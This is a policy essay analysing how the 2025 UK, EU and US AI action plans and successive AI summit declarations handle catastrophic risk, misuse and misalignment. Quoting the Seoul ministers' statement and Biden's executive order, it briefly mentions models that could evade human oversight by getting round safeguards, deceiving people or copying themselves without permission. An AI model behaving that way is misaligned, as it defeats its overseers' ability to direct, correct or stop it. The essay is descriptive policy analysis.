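# How the 2025 US, UK and EU AI action plans describe catastrophic risk

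## The three plans and how to read their risk passages

The British government published an action plan for artificial intelligence in January 2025, followed by the European Commission in April and the White House in July. All three plans are mainly about growth through more data centres, faster adoption of AI by firms and public offices, and a bigger share of the industry for their own side. They cover risk much more briefly. Yet in November 2023 the same three had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and it is not obvious from the plans what became of that warning.

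*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a move from talk of "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, reported a "marked tone shift" in Washington. But tone is poor evidence of what officials think about a danger. If they have stopped talking about it, they may have stopped believing in it, or they may have given responsibility for it to an office with a less striking name. To tell which, one has to compare each passage with what came before it and what officials did afterwards.

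### Who wrote the plans, and whom they bind

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, wrote it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had commissioned it in July 2024, as he explained in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The plan is labelled "Independent report" on its title page, although Kyle wrote the foreword and laid the document before Parliament. In a little over 8,000 words, Clifford makes 50 numbered recommendations in three groups: foundations such as computing power, data and skills; adoption across the economy; and British companies at the leading edge of the technology.

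Clifford's recommendations are not binding. Any weight they have comes from the government's reply of the same day, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), which has a table with one row for each recommendation. Ministers agreed to 47 and partly agreed to two (a licensed set of British media for training AI, and visas for graduates of certain foreign universities). They answered the recommendation on copyright and data mining only by saying that they had launched a consultation. Most rows name a responsible department, and nearly all give a date. Still, "Agree" is a ministry's promise, and a later minister can drop it without breaking any law.

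The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed on 9 April as COM(2025) 165. It is a communication, a document in which the Commission, the EU's executive, tells the European Parliament, the member states and two advisory committees what it intends to do. Its 24 numbered pages cover five domains: computing infrastructure, data, adoption in strategic industries, skills, and easier compliance with existing EU rules. The plan is mainly about funding and computing infrastructure. The Commission wants up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, and at least triple the EU's current data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

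A communication creates no legal duties either. The Commission ends most chapters with a box of "Key Commission actions", dated by quarter or year, and some of these are promises to propose something later. For instance, it planned to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act around the turn of 2026, which the Parliament and the Council would then have to pass. The law that binds companies in the EU is the AI Act, in force since August 2024, and the Commission treats it as settled background to the rest of the plan.

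Donald Trump ordered the American plan three days into his second term, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 31 January 2025). The order gave the responsible officials 180 days to "develop and submit to the President" a plan, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race", on 23 July, day 181. It bears the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan has 23 pages of text and three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under 30 headings, it lists 90 "Recommended Policy Actions", by the count in AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

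These actions are instructions to federal agencies at most. The three signatories describe their objective as "policy recommendations", and Rubio, in the White House press release (2025), spoke of goals that "set expectations for the Federal Government". Lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery called them "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, but a few paragraphs later mistakenly wrote that the plan "specifically requires" a department to revise a document. The AGORA database's entry, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the plan as "enacted", one of the database's own categories, although Congress had not passed it into law. AGORA's editors correctly add that the document applies mainly to government and not to the private sector. The plan itself places no obligations on companies, though an agency may later turn a recommended action into a binding rule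 that they would have to obey.

### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical systems. None of the three plans contains the phrase. Searching for it reveals little, because officials can discuss an engineered epidemic or a crippled power grid without using the word "catastrophic".

The worry is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Clifford puts the computing power behind the frontier models of 2024 at 10,000 times the 2019 figure, and thought similar growth likely by 2029. A sentence about "frontier models" therefore covers different models depending on the year in which someone acts on it.

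An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testing whether a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus measures capability, while testing whether it still follows its instructions when it has a chance to cheat measures behaviour. The White House uses the word more broadly, for the way the industry "assesses the performance and reliability" of AI systems, and also wants test sites in farming and transport. The word "evaluation" in a plan therefore doesn't prove that anyone is testing for danger, so the reader has to check what each test measures.

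Interpretability research tries to explain, from a model's internal workings, why it produces a given output. This is useful because evaluators mostly observe a model from outside. A model can pass a test for reasons the tester has not understood, and may then fail in a situation the tester did not think of.

The remaining terms concern where the danger comes from. An AI system might, for example, supply the design for a pathogen that kills a great many people. If a terrorist asked for the design, this is misuse, and the danger comes from the user. If nobody asked, and the system produced the design while pursuing an aim that its developers or users did not intend, the cause is misalignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but doesn't always, since an engineer might notice the fault and switch the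 system off. People could conceivably also lose control without a misaligned system, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Against misuse, a government can screen customers, guard models against theft and prosecute offenders. These measures do little if the system itself is the source of the harm. For that, a government needs research into why models behave as they do, tests of their behaviour, and dependable ways to shut them down. Some accidents are neither misuse nor misalignment, such as a model breaking down in a hospital or a control room. Clifford expected "agentic systems" very soon, which he described as systems that take an objective and "then reason, plan and act to achieve it". He presented this as an economic prospect, but the same ability makes misalignment more pressing, because an agent,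 unlike a system that only answers questions, does not need a person to act on its output.

### Denied, reframed or quietly kept

A government that has changed how it writes about catastrophic risk may have denied the risk, reframed it or quietly kept it. Denying the risk means stating that it is false or small. Reframing it means keeping the hazard but changing who causes it or which word names it. For example, an official might still write about engineered epidemics but blame a hostile state, where an earlier official had also worried about the AI model. Quietly keeping the risk means continuing the same tasks and institutions without naming it.

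Each reading needs its own kind of evidence. To show denial, a reader needs a quotable sentence that denies the risk. Reframing can only be seen by comparing the plan with an earlier text on the same hazard. Evidence of quiet keeping is mostly outside the text, such as whether an office still has its staff, its money and its list of tests. The readings can also overlap. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests reframing, but if the staff went on running the same tests, the government also kept the work.

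If a plan doesn't mention catastrophic risk, that alone doesn't show why. Kyle had asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities, so Clifford could have left out the risk without denying it. The European Commission could have left large-scale risk to the AI Act. An official who thought the whole worry was nonsense would also write nothing about it. An omission is easier to interpret when there is a second fact to go with it, such as an earlier version that contained the missing words, or a task that stopped when the words were removed.

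This method makes readers slow to conclude that a government has dismissed catastrophic risk. A critic could fairly object that officials rarely announce a denial, and that a government wanting to drop the subject would stay silent about it. Readers can answer this objection by checking budgets and staffing, which are easier to verify than motives. A government that has really dropped the subject will sooner or later stop paying people to deal with it.

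### Four questions, and one sentence

The same four questions apply to every passage:

1. Which harm do the authors name?
2. Who or what causes it: a criminal, a foreign state, the system itself?
3. How large do they say it is?
4. Who must do what about it, and what obliges them?

The last question, whether a passage commits anyone to act, is the easiest to get wrong, because plans like these often use "must" and "will" without a firm commitment behind them. The layout of the plans helps. The UK government's response lists departments and dates, and the European Commission's plan gives dates for the Commission's own actions. America's AI Action Plan usually names a lead agency but sets no deadlines.

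Near the end of its introduction, America's AI Action Plan sets out three principles that apply to all its pillars. The first concerns American workers, and the second concerns keeping AI systems free of ideological bias. The third is that the country must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing its advanced technologies, and must also "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The plan adds that this will require "constant vigilance", but the introduction does not elaborate.

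The sentence is vague about harm in both halves. The first half mentions misuse and theft without saying what someone might do with the technology, and the second refers only to "risks". Neither half mentions weapons or casualties.

The first half of the passage attributes the risk to malicious actors, while the second names only AI as the source. Because the second half is a separate task, it leaves room for a danger that involves no criminal or spy. It would be wrong to read this as a reference to misalignment specifically, because people also use "risks from AI" for forged videos and lost jobs.

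The words "emerging" and "unforeseen" don't indicate how large the risks are. "Emerging" suggests something new or growing, and an unforeseen risk is almost by definition one that can't be estimated. The US plan's introduction uses the word "dangerous" once, to describe the Biden administration's actions on AI, which Trump had rescinded.

The "we must" passage names no responsible agency and recommends no action. It says the country must *prevent* misuse and theft, but only *monitor* for other risks. Evaluators can test for hazards that somebody has already thought of, but catching unforeseen ones takes incident reports, open-ended probing and people with time to follow up what looks strange.

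The sentence calls for constant vigilance, so the plan does not flatly deny the risks. But the admission is slight, and some readers won't see it, because the short introduction on the White House's web page *America's AI Action Plan* omits the sentence and the copy in AGORA's database begins at the first pillar. We would need to compare the sentence with an older text to tell whether the plan reframes an older worry. Whether the plan quietly keeps one depends on whether any of its later recommended actions gives a particular agency the job of watching for such risks.

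## The 2023 Bletchley wording and what became of it

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a joint declaration (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined the declaration a year later. Because the US, UK and EU all accepted this text, it is the natural benchmark for their 2025 plans. Its fourth paragraph deals with the most capable models.

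Much of the rest of the Bletchley Declaration would fit in a growth plan. It begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and lists everyday concerns such as bias and privacy. A government could have followed most of the declaration in 2025 without mentioning catastrophic risk.

### The frontier paragraph, clause by clause

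The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of "today's most advanced models". It also covers some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, if it could cause harm. The declaration gives no example of such a system, but a program that designs proteins might qualify. "Today" was November 2023, so the leading models of every later year fall under the definition.

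The Bletchley Declaration says that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The wording about control is clumsy, perhaps because 29 delegations had to accept it, but it describes what engineers call misalignment. It is also milder than "loss of control". The declaration says both problems arise partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

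The signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They treat disinformation differently, as an existing risk that frontier systems "may amplify", although summaries often list it as a third domain.

The signatories then write, in the sentence people remember, that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They say only that such harm is possible, not how likely it is. "Even" places catastrophe at the far end of a range that starts with serious harm. They give no death toll and do not mention human extinction. "Deliberate or unintentional" roughly repeats the pairing of misuse and control, though unintentional harm also covers ordinary accidents. They attribute the harm to the models' "most significant capabilities", which leaves open whether a person or a system would be to blame.

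The signatories make modest commitments. They affirm that understanding the risks, and the actions that would address them, is "especially urgent", and they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their agenda has two parts, a shared body of evidence and national policies that include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. These policies may differ according to "national circumstances". The declaration assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but sets no penalty. It therefore placed no duty on the three governments that their 2025 plans could have breached, and the most those plans could do was stop repeating a shared judgement of the risks.

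America's AI Action Plan calls for the country to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The Bletchley Declaration also uses the phrase "unforeseen risks", in the paragraph before the one on frontier models, to refer to AI that manipulates content or produces deceptive content. This is another reason not to read the American phrase as a reference to catastrophe.

### Seoul, May 2024: "severe" risks

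South Korea and the UK chaired the second summit, in Seoul, which produced two main texts that give different impressions. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one of them, a short declaration, on 21 May 2024. In the version on the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) page, Bletchley's paragraph on frontier AI is reduced to a mention of "the broad range of risks from AI", and safety has become one of three "inter-related goals", with innovation and inclusivity. Anyone who read only this text would conclude that governments had begun to retreat from the Bletchley wording within seven months.

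Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement the next day, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. They wrote of "severe risks" and, again, did not use the word "catastrophic". They described the hazards much more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. A model could pose a severe risk, they wrote, if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Another source of severe risk was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

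The addition of "propensity" is important because it refers to what a model tends to do by itself, which a government worried only about criminals would have no reason to mention. The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic systems, replacing Bletchley's roundabout clause with the technical word. However, they did not name cyberattacks among the severe risks.

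They also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a risk would become severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* listed these thresholds first in its press summary. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

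A search for the word "catastrophic" would therefore wrongly suggest that the concern had vanished by May 2024. That month in Seoul, American, British and European representatives agreed to the most detailed account of it that any of these summits produced.

### Paris, February 2025: "information integrity"

France and India chaired the next meeting, the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, four weeks after the UK published its plan. The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU. The statement's main priorities include access to AI, jobs, energy use and the environment.

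The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They then promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risks" in the statement. Disinformation, which the signatories had treated as a side effect at Bletchley, is the only danger left from that declaration's frontier paragraph. The statement omits biotechnology, cybersecurity, control and alignment, as well as the thresholds that ministers had meant to propose by then.

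The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note at the head of the published copy. That restriction does not explain why the statement leaves out biological weapons. According to the same note, previous summits took the same approach, and the Seoul text still mentioned biological weapons.

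Before the summit opened, Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft dated 30 January. It also quoted Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complaining that the draft said "absolutely nothing" about the dangers of superintelligent systems. The final text did not address his objection.

Neither the UK nor the US signed, and their reasons, so far as they gave any, differed. A British spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the government agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and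 security". Five months later the minister Baroness Twycross repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that the UK had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross 2025).

Taken literally, this is a complaint that the statement was too weak on danger. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. His doubt is reasonable, since officials never named a sentence they would have added. Still, the explanation fits the reframing reading well, because British officials did not dismiss the danger but called it a matter of national security, not safety.

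The American government "declined to set out its reasons" for not signing the Paris declaration, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) relays press reports that the Americans objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". This is second-hand but plausible, because the words come from the declaration's title. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris. Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Vance also said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. America's AI Action Plan later cited the speech in its second footnote, which appears in the copy of the introduction posted by Chiang.

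Vance's argument was about regulation. He may well have thought that people exaggerated the danger, but someone can oppose rules on a technology without believing it harmless. His refusal to sign the Paris statement can't count as a rejection of the Bletchley wording, because the statement no longer contained it.

### New Delhi, February 2026: "potential security aspects"

Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the closing declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has the full text and the list of endorsers. The US and the UK are on the list this time, along with China. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The closest section, "Secure and Trusted AI", includes the remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains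 important".

That remark looks like a weakened version of a sentence in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". By 2026, "risks" had become "security aspects", the mention of actions was gone, and "especially urgent" had become "remains important". The wording is close, but the text doesn't show whether the drafters were working from the older sentence. A draft of 10 February, circulated in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the sentence in its final form, so the change was not a last-minute concession.

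The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" from the frontier risks of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris to development and growth. That is fair for New Delhi, but Paris should not be grouped with Bletchley and Seoul, since its signatories had already left frontier risks out.

The host's choice of theme probably did more to make the later texts bland than the number of parties that had to accept them. Britain convened a meeting on safety, France one on "action" and India one on "impact", and each text reflects its host's theme. A text that nearly ninety parties must accept tends to become vaguer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because China, the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all accepted "catastrophic" in 2023.

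Britain's decision to sign this declaration is hard to reconcile with its stated reason for not signing the Paris statement in 2025, which was that the text did not go far enough on national security. This declaration hardly goes further, with a single mention of "potential security aspects". Ministers may have objected to the Paris language on global governance more than they said, or they may have decided that summit texts no longer mattered enough to refuse.

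### Counting words in the three plans

The four terms most closely tied to the Bletchley paragraph are "catastrophic" (and related words), "existential", "misalignment" (and related words) and "loss of control". None of them appears in the full text of any of the three 2025 plans. The table compares these terms with four more common ones. Its figures cover most of Clifford's plan, from the foreword to the start of the chapter on national champions, and the first eight pages of the Commission's plan (the introduction and the supercomputing programmes).

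| Term | UK plan, foreword to opening of section 3 | EU plan, pages 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| catastroph- | 0 | 0 |
| existential | 0 | 0 |
| misalign- | 0 | 0 |
| loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| safety | 14 | 1 |
| security | 8 | 3 |
| risk | 7 | 0 |
| AGI | 0 | 2 |

The word "risk" occurs seven times in the UK government's plan, but only one of those uses concerns danger from AI in general. Kyle uses it once, in the foreword, for the danger of Britain falling behind the US and China. Clifford uses it twice when he weighs the "risks from underinvesting and underpreparing" against those of doing the opposite. Another use concerns the security and sustainability of data centres, and two concern a possible regulator with a higher "risk tolerance" that would take on liability for the products it licensed. The remaining use is in Clifford's statement that government must protect citizens from "the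 most significant risks presented by AI".

"Safety", by contrast, appears fourteen times. Three of these uses are in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and most of the others refer to safety research or to British leadership in it. Clifford wrote about the institute the UK had built but said little about why the country needed it.

In the first eight pages of the European Commission's plan, "risk" appears only within the word "derisking", which refers to private investment in gigafactories. "Safety" appears once, in a reference to the EU's single set of safety rules, including the AI Act. These pages probably understate how often the Commission writes about risk, because it discusses compliance with the Act in the last chapter. Both mentions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission describes as matching human capabilities, present it as something Europe should build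 towards, without a warning.

A count of the word "security" in the American plan would be even less informative. Trump's epigraph calls it "a national security imperative" for the country to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", so security there means being ahead of everyone else. Elsewhere the plan uses the word to introduce passages about weapons, so a reader has to check each passage to see which meaning is intended.

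### Comparing like with like

The absence of the Bletchley phrase counts as a disappearance only if a growth plan would ever have included it. An earlier domestic text from the same government is a fairer comparison than the summit declaration.

The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan for investment, adoption and skills, predates the Bletchley wording. It said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a reference to misalignment made when the leading models were far weaker than those of 2025. A growth strategy can include such a statement, so the genre alone doesn't explain why Clifford left it out.

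Clifford's plan may not describe the hazard because the government already had a body to study it. In 2021 there was no such body, and one sentence in a strategy was most of what the government had done about the problem. By 2025 it had the AI Safety Institute, and in recommendation 23 Clifford asks ministers to "support and grow" the Institute and to expand its research on model evaluations. This supports the reading that the work continued with little publicity, although the plan doesn't explain which dangers the Institute was set up to study.

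The 2025 US plan can be compared with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley opened. Like the plan, the order gave federal agencies tasks across the whole field of AI and had a section on promoting innovation and competition, though it was not a growth strategy. It described dangers by how they would come about rather than relying on the word "catastrophic". Its definition of the models whose developers had to report to the government covered those that could pose a serious risk, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

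This makes the American omission more significant than the British one, because a US presidential order had mentioned such risks less than two years earlier. Trump revoked that order, including its legal definition, on his first day back in office. America's AI Action Plan keeps the hazards involving weapons and cyberattacks. It also recommends research on AI "control", though it takes careful reading to establish what the word means in the plan.

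The closest precedent for the Commission's 2025 plan is its AI innovation package of January 2024, a programme for supercomputing and startups in which it announced the AI Factories that the 2025 plan expands. Negotiators had by then reached a political deal on the AI Act, and the Commission could leave dangerous models to that law, much as it did again in 2025. The European case is the weakest evidence for a change of mind, because funding plans and the Act already had separate roles when the Commission wrote the 2025 plan.

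### Whether anyone took back the endorsement

None of the three governments appears to have withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's page on the declaration, updated on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit, still named the US, the UK and the EU in June 2026. This is only modest evidence, because the page lists the countries "represented" in 2023, and the UK would have no reason to edit that list if one of them later became less supportive. The declaration also has no procedure for leaving. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 ended a domestic policy and did not affect the declaration.

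The EU has done the most to preserve the wording. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by 6 February 2025 all member states had voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement, which praises Bletchley. More importantly, a recital in the AI Act repeats the clause about unintended issues of control almost word for word. American and British representatives accepted the language of severe risk and misalignment in Seoul in May 2024, but they did not sign the Paris statement, and the New Delhi declaration they did endorse contains none of that language.

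## The UK plan: safety as a national strength

Matt Clifford first mentions AI safety near the start of the UK government's plan, in a list of four national strengths. They are research talent, startups, the London offices of leading AI companies, and "global leadership on AI safety and governance via the AI Safety Institute", which he pairs with a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach". He calls all four "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of AI. Peter Kyle similarly writes in the foreword that he wants Britain to lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety".

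Both men present safety as an achievement. Ministers had paired safety with opportunity before. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also began with growth, productivity and health, and declared the government "determined to seize these opportunities". But that government had just signed the Bletchley warning, which Clifford's plan omits while offering the same reassurance.

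### A judgement about investment

Clifford ends his introduction by saying that the risks "from underinvesting and underpreparing" seem "much greater than the risks from the opposite". The opposite here is overinvesting and overpreparing. Someone who read the line on its own could take "the opposite" to mean pressing ahead with AI. They might then conclude that Clifford considered the dangers of AI small compared with the harm of missing out, which would be close to denying catastrophic risk.

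The surrounding sentences rule this out. Just before, Clifford says that nobody knows what AI will look like in a decade, though experts on balance expect rapid progress. Just after, he argues that Britain will benefit from today's systems, and from spending on infrastructure and talent, even if progress slows. If progress continues, only countries with a stake in advanced AI will help to shape it. He calls this an "asymmetric bet". So by the opposite of underinvesting he means overinvesting, and the risk he plays down is that Britain pays for data centres and training it turns out not to need.

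In this bet, Clifford counts rapid AI progress only as the case in which investment pays off most, although AI's dangers would grow along with its benefits. "Underpreparing" could include failing to prepare for accidents or attacks, but his examples are all about benefits and influence. Adding the dangers might not change his advice to invest, because most frontier models come from American companies that would go on building them whatever Britain spent, but it would change what the money should buy.

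### "The most significant risks"

In Section 1.4 of the plan, on regulation and safety, Clifford writes that ministers must protect the public from "the most significant risks presented by AI" and win its trust, with particular regard to marginalised groups. He adds that they must do this without blocking AI's "transformative potential". He does not list the risks. His mention of marginalised groups suggests everyday harms such as discrimination, but the recommendation that follows concerns frontier models. The only failure he describes is a regulatory one, which could slow the adoption of AI in medicine.

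In recommendation 23, Clifford wants AISI to expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. He doesn't define the last two, but "foundational safety" normally means work on methods for making AI systems safe, and "societal resilience" means a society's ability to withstand the harm they cause. All three would be useful against catastrophic risk. His reasons for funding them are about standing. He says AISI was the first safety institute to test frontier models before release, brings Britain international influence, and needs money to stay attractive to top researchers.

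The same recommendation contains Clifford's only advice on frontier regulation. He thinks it "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the government will regulate these models, and he wants any new rules to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI has built up. This concern is practical, because AISI tests models before release with the companies' permission, and companies might be less open with the testers if a law made them enforcers. But he doesn't say what regulation should prevent. Of the four questions, he answers only the last, about who must act, and only in part.

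Recommendation 29 adds grants for research on "systemic AI safety" and government-backed tools to check that AI systems "work as intended". Such tools might catch some misaligned behaviour, although Clifford's stated purpose is to increase trust and adoption.

In Recommendation 28, Clifford wants regulators to report each year on how they have helped AI-driven growth. If they still lack the incentive to promote innovation, he suggests a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products, override the rules of a particular sector and take on the liability. He would begin with specific applications on a small scale. The risks he means are those of products on trial, such as the driverless vehicles, drones and robots mentioned in the preceding recommendation, not catastrophic risks. Still, whenever Clifford discusses how much risk the state should accept,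 he wants it to accept more. In the last chapter he praises "early tolerance for scientific and technical risk" in investment, and in the conclusion he tells the government to "absorb some risk".

### Influence through ownership

Clifford's last chapter comes closest to explaining how Britain could affect the safety of the models. He argues that the people and countries that decide how AI systems operate, "including their approach to safety", will have great influence over everyone else's lives, and that Britain therefore needs "national champions" at the frontier. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer companies investment, sites for computing, data and help with recruiting. In return it would get a share of the profits and influence over how frontier AI is governed.

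Clifford's argument relies on bargaining to make AI safer, but a government that owns part of an AI company earns more when the company releases its models sooner, so it has a financial reason to overlook hazards. Clifford does not discuss this conflict. His argument also works only if the British company is at the frontier, since a minor developer has little influence over the leading ones.

### What ministers promised

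On the same day, ministers went further than their adviser. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) agrees to recommendation 23 and makes three promises. DSIT would confirm AISI's funding through the coming spending reviews and consult on a law to protect people and assets from the "critical risks" of the most powerful next-generation models. The government also "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body", meaning one whose existence and duties rest on an act of Parliament. The date listed beside these promises is spring 2025.

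The wording on risk is the most direct in either document. Ministers attributed the danger to the most powerful current and future models, not to AI in general. They named no harm, and "critical" gives only a rough idea of the scale of the risk. They also justified the law first as a source of "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". The verbs differ in strength too, since a promise to consult on a law commits a department to asking questions, while an intention commits it to less.

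The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that DSIT intended the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to move AISI to arm's length from ministers. Neither step would have placed a heavy burden on companies that were already keeping those commitments.

Ministers were more cautious about recommendation 28. They agreed to request reports from regulators with significant AI activities, but their answer does not mention the body with a higher risk tolerance.

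Two weeks later, on 29 January, Kyle (2025) sent the final International AI Safety Report to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the dangers of advanced AI. Kyle began his covering letter with the growth plan and said that the steps already taken on safety and trust put the government "in a position to harness AI's incredible potential". He again described safety as something Britain had under control, though he was also passing on a warning.

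### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The US dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute later that year. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

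The press release is more specific than Clifford's plan, which never mentions weapons, but every harm it lists is one that people commit. Kyle spoke of protecting people from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", which covers deliberate harm but leaves out the unintentional harm in Bletchley's phrase "deliberate or unintentional".

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as making child abuse images with AI. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier models. Officials said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". If Hogarth was right, the institute lost very little, and its new name described its existing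 work more accurately.

In another letter to Onwurah, on 24 February, Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons for the change. He argued that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He said other DSIT programmes would deal with bias. He had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", since a security risk was a security risk whatever its origin.

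The letter ends with a passage that has no equivalent in the press release. Citing Bengio's report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves", if people no longer directed and checked them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". He made the same point to the House of Commons that day and said the institute would be "critical to this mission", in a statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). In effect, he had assigned AISI the problem of misalignment, which was missing from the name and list of examples he had announced ten days earlier.

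People who relied on the press release drew stronger conclusions than the letter supports. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would give up its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime. That was wrong even according to the press release, in which officials promised to study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* treated the new name as a sign of a change in posture.

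The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had a different objection. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, its researchers interpreted the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. They argued that such systems are themselves a security risk because of their cyber vulnerabilities. The stated purpose of the partnership was to assess risks, which partly answers their objection. But in the same press release, ministers announced an agreement to explore the use of AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the UK institute tests. If the government wants to buy from Anthropic, it has some reason to hope that the company's models do well in those tests.

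There was also a domestic argument for the renaming. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had earlier called fears for human existence exaggerated and asked for more attention to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. Kyle's examples are close to the committee's. A defender could say that he was responding to Parliament, and that testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is work on catastrophic risk under either name.

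### Staff, money and "One Year On"

Accounts of the institute's later work largely support that defender. In January 2026, eleven months after the renaming, the UK government published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, in which ministers said they had backed AISI with £240 million at the 2025 spending review to expand its work on "frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience". These are Clifford's three kinds of research, almost word for word. The institute had more than 100 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had tested 30 frontier models.

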